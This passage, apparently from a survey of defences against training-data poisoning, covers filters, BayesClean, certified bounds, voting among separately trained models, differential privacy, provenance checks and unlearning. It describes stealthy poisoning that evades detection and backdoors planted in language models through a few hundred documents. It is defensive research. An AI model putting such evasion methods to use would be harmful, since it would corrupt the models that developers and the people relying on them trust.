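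The filter also learns what is normal from the poisoned data. Koh and colleagues point out that a poison point far from all genuine data can pass a nearest-neighbour check if other poison points are close to it. Such checks work better against independent errors, because those rarely cluster.

Poison points that look normal each do less harm. In the one-slope example, keeping the poison within the range of the clean data raised the number of points needed from four to 100. Filters can therefore force an attacker to add many more points, even when they don't catch the poison.

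### Defences that make the model worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured this trade-off for regression in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026). Their attacker maximises

$$w \times \text{damage} \;-\; (1-w) \times \text{risk of detection}$$

The attacker ignores detection when $w = 1$ and prioritises avoiding it when $w = 0.1$. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and replaces up to 45% of the training records with poison.

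TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER were tested on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. Without a defence, attacks that gave more weight to damage did more damage. But when $w$ was 0.1, most defences left the model less accurate than no defence at all. Even when the attacker ignored detection, some defences helped only at poisoning rates below about 15%. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except appliances. Neural networks were more vulnerable to the attacks than linear regression, and on the loan data the defences helped them less.

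The settings partly explain these poor results. Users of TRIM and SEVER must choose in advance how many records to reject, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose 40% throughout. At a poisoning rate of 4%, this discards at least nine genuine records for every poison one. Jagielski and colleagues had given TRIM the correct number. In practice, someone training a model doesn't know that number, so their results would probably fall between those of the two studies.

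A defence can fail even when it is given the number of poison points, as the one-slope example shows. In a similar test with synthetic data, TRIM was given this number but began to miss some poison points at a poisoning rate of about 24%. By then the poison had moved the line so far that genuine points no longer had clearly smaller errors than poison points.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed a defence called BayesClean that doesn't need an estimate of the number of poison points. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values for each record as well as a prediction. The variance of that range is

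$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat\beta^{-1} + x_*^\top\, \Sigma\, x_*$$

where $\hat\beta^{-1}$ is the estimated noise in the data and the other term is the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. BayesClean rejects records that lie too far from their predictions relative to $\sigma_*$. Poison that disagrees with the genuine data raises the noise estimate and widens the range. This makes BayesClean less likely to discard genuine records when the poison has already shifted the line.

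On linear regression, BayesClean performed about as well as the other defences at low poisoning rates when the attacker did not try to avoid detection. It beat most of them at rates above roughly 20% to 30%, including against attacks designed to evade detection. Few attackers control that much of a dataset, although Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that it could happen when many sensors share a security flaw.

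BayesClean was less reliable on neural networks, where it sometimes increased the error. It can also discard a lot of genuine data. In the tests, it kept only records within about half a standard deviation of the prediction, a band that contains 38% of the data if the errors follow a bell curve. The attacks did not target BayesClean, so the results don't yet show that it withstands poison designed to avoid it. An attacker who knew about it could try to widen the range of values it accepts.

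### Certificates for a fixed filter

Instead of testing one attack after another, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated a limit on all attacks that must pass a given filter. If $F$ is the set of points that the filter accepts, then for any parameters $\theta$,

$$\text{worst-case average loss} \;\lesssim\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \frac{p}{n}\, \max_{z \in F}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$ is the average loss on the clean data. The limit holds because the learner minimises the loss on everything it keeps, so its model can't fit the combined data worse than $\theta$ does. No poison point can add more to the loss of $\theta$ than the worst point in $F$. The learner looks for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit.

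The limit is approximate because it assumes that the model's loss on new data is close to its loss on the clean training data, and that the filter doesn't remove important genuine points. Calculating it also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences in advance rather than to guarantee the accuracy of a system in use.

At a poisoning rate of 23%, the filter based on the true class centres had a certified error limit of 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The actual attacks caused an error of at most 4%.

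When the filter estimated the class centres from the poisoned data instead, the attacker could move the centres and get more harmful points accepted. At the same poisoning rate, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. Having a reference that the attacker can't change therefore mattered far more than the filter's exact rule. The certificates showed that both tasks were still safe with estimated centres at poisoning rates below about 5%.

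### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that limits the effect of poison without trying to recognise it. The learner divides the training data into $k$ groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on that example. It trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction. An added poison point enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

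Suppose 250 models vote on an image. The winning label gets 180 votes, the runner-up 60, and other labels share the remaining 10. If an attacker turns 60 votes from the winner to the runner-up, both have 120. In general, the prediction survives

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed points, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winner and runner-up. The term $t$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if not. The prediction therefore survives 60 or 59 points. Altering an existing record can count as two changes, since it removes one record and adds another.

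This certificate doesn't require clean data. If the learner's data already contain up to $r$ added points, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them, though it may still be wrong.

Voting can also protect against backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The learner counts the votes on the input that contains the trigger. The protection fails if the trigger can fool models trained on clean data.

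Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Nine images are about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The metagradient descent attack needed to poison 2.5% of the training data to lower overall accuracy by 14 points. Poison between those two rates may or may not do serious harm.

Voting leaves each model with less data to learn from. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on 200 images, about 20 per class. Using fewer groups makes each model more accurate but leaves fewer votes to protect the result. Against attackers who can only change labels, Levine and Feizi make up for some of the lost data by letting every model learn from all the images but only its own group's labels.

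The lethal dose conjecture implies that this drawback is largely unavoidable. If a learner needs $n$ examples to get an input right, a defence can divide $N$ training examples into about $N/n$ groups, and the vote stays correct with up to half that many poison points. Wang and colleagues show that, if the conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A learner that needs fewer examples therefore improves both accuracy and protection.

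### Certified training and differential privacy

Newer certificates, developed since 2024, cover the training procedure itself. At each training step, *Abstract Gradient Training* computes a range for every parameter that includes every value an allowed attack could produce. If every model within the final ranges gives the same prediction, no allowed attack can change that prediction.

These ranges are hard to keep narrow. Suppose the learner averages the gradients of 1,000 records, limits each gradient to between −1 and 1 for every parameter, and uses a step size of 0.1. Replacing 10 records can directly shift a parameter by at most 0.002 in one step. Over 1,000 steps these shifts could add up to 2, although ordinary training would often undo much of this. In a neural network, the shifted parameters also change the gradients of the genuine records, which widens the range further.

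Tighter limits on each gradient and shorter training narrow the ranges, but both can lower accuracy. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids much of the widening, but they could run it only on very small problems.

Differential privacy offers a different guarantee. Its purpose is to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in the training data. Training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

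$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big)$$

Here $M(D)$ is the model trained on $D$, and training is partly random. For $k$ added records, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose clean training has a 2% chance of producing a model that misjudges a particular applicant, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Ten poison points can raise this chance to at most 5.4%. For 40 points the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Many practical systems use a weaker guarantee that allows a small additional probability of failure.

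Learners usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's gradient and adding random noise to every update. The noise lowers accuracy, especially in small datasets. Differential privacy also limits the influence of genuine records as much as false ones, so a model that barely responds to a few poison points can't learn much from a genuine group of the same size. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, for example, 20 records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.22, whether they are false or come from real self-employed borrowers.

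### Trusted data and provenance

A small trusted dataset can help the learner find poison that a filter would miss. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested a defence called DUTI, which looks for the training records that most influence the error on trusted records. DUTI did well on most datasets but poorly on house prices. In each test, the trusted set was about 3% the size of the training set, which meant only eight records for house prices.

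A trusted set can be large enough to measure overall accuracy but too small to protect a rare group. If 2% of applicants are self-employed, a random trusted set of 100 records will contain two of them on average, but about 13% of such sets will contain none. The learner should therefore collect trusted records from each group it needs to protect. It also has to prevent attackers from altering or adding to these records, since poison in the trusted set would compromise every defence that relies on it.

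Provenance checks record who supplied each training example, when, and what happened to it afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint stored with each example shows whether anyone has altered it since. These checks can stop an attack on a stored dataset without lowering the model's accuracy, but they can't detect false data from an insider who is allowed to add examples.

Knowing the source also lets the learner test related records together. Jagielski and colleagues tested a defence called RONI, which removes a record if leaving it out improves the model. RONI often fails because a single poisoned record may have little effect. Leaving out all of one contributor's records would reveal more about a coordinated attack. The warfarin data has 59 contributors, so this check would mean retraining the model 59 times, and each fit takes seconds. A contributor could also stand out because its patients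 are different, so an unusual result should be investigated before it is treated as poisoning.

### Removing poison after training

If a developer discovers poison after training, the simplest remedy is to delete it and retrain the model. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the effect of chosen examples.

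Unlearning is unreliable even when the developer knows exactly which examples are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One method, PGU, preserved the network's accuracy on test images when the attacker had changed 2,500 labels, but not when the attacker had changed 5,000. For both wrong labels and backdoors, how well unlearning worked varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings.

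Usually the developer finds only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that even retraining can then fail, because the remaining poison creates the backdoor again. For example, if an attacker adds 500 documents to a language model's training data and the developer finds half of them, the other 250 could still be enough for a simple backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues tested.

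Schoepf and Foster's method is meant to remove a backdoor using only the poisoned examples that the developer has found. Unlearning with this method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to trace a model's unwanted behaviour back to the training examples responsible. This could help a developer find more of the poison, but influence scores are less accurate for groups of examples that work together.

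### Choosing a defence

For a small clinical table, such as the warfarin data, controlling who can add records probably matters most. The hospital can use medical knowledge to decide which values and combinations to allow, so that poison can't shift the limits. It can then fit both an ordinary and a robust regression and compare them on trusted patient records, since the robust one may be worse.

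Voting among 250 models isn't practical with so few patients, but a smaller version may be. The hospital could divide the 59 contributors into 11 groups, train a model on each group's data and use the median predicted dose. One dishonest contributor could then corrupt only one model, and the median would stay within the range of the honest models' predictions as long as no more than five models were corrupted. Each model would be trained on only about 500 patients, so the hospital would need to check that the doses were still accurate enough.

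The hospital could also flag individual predictions that depend on a few records. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates how robust a single prediction is to changes in the training labels. One of its examples is a loan applicant who poisons the data to get approved. The same measure could help a patient or borrower challenge a decision that rests on doubtful records.

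For an image model, voting gives the clearest guarantee, but training every model from scratch lowers accuracy too much on tasks like CIFAR-10. A developer with a trusted pretrained network can reuse its layers and train only a final layer on each group of training data. Final layers take little compute to train and need fewer examples, so the developer can split the data into more groups and get more votes. The defence depends on the pretrained network being clean, because a backdoor in it could affect every vote.

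For a model trained on text from the web, current certificates are far too weak or expensive. A vote among models that could withstand 250 poison documents would require at least 500 models, each trained on no more than 0.2% of the text. With differential privacy, 250 documents could still double the chance of a bad outcome unless $\varepsilon$ was below 0.003. Developers have to rely mainly on recording where text came from, limiting how much any one source contributes and filtering out suspicious documents. A text-quality filter can catch gibberish, such as Bouaziz and colleagues' optimised passages, but would be much less likely to catch fluent misinformation. Developers can also add trusted examples and test for the behaviours they fear most, although a test without the right trigger can miss a backdoor.
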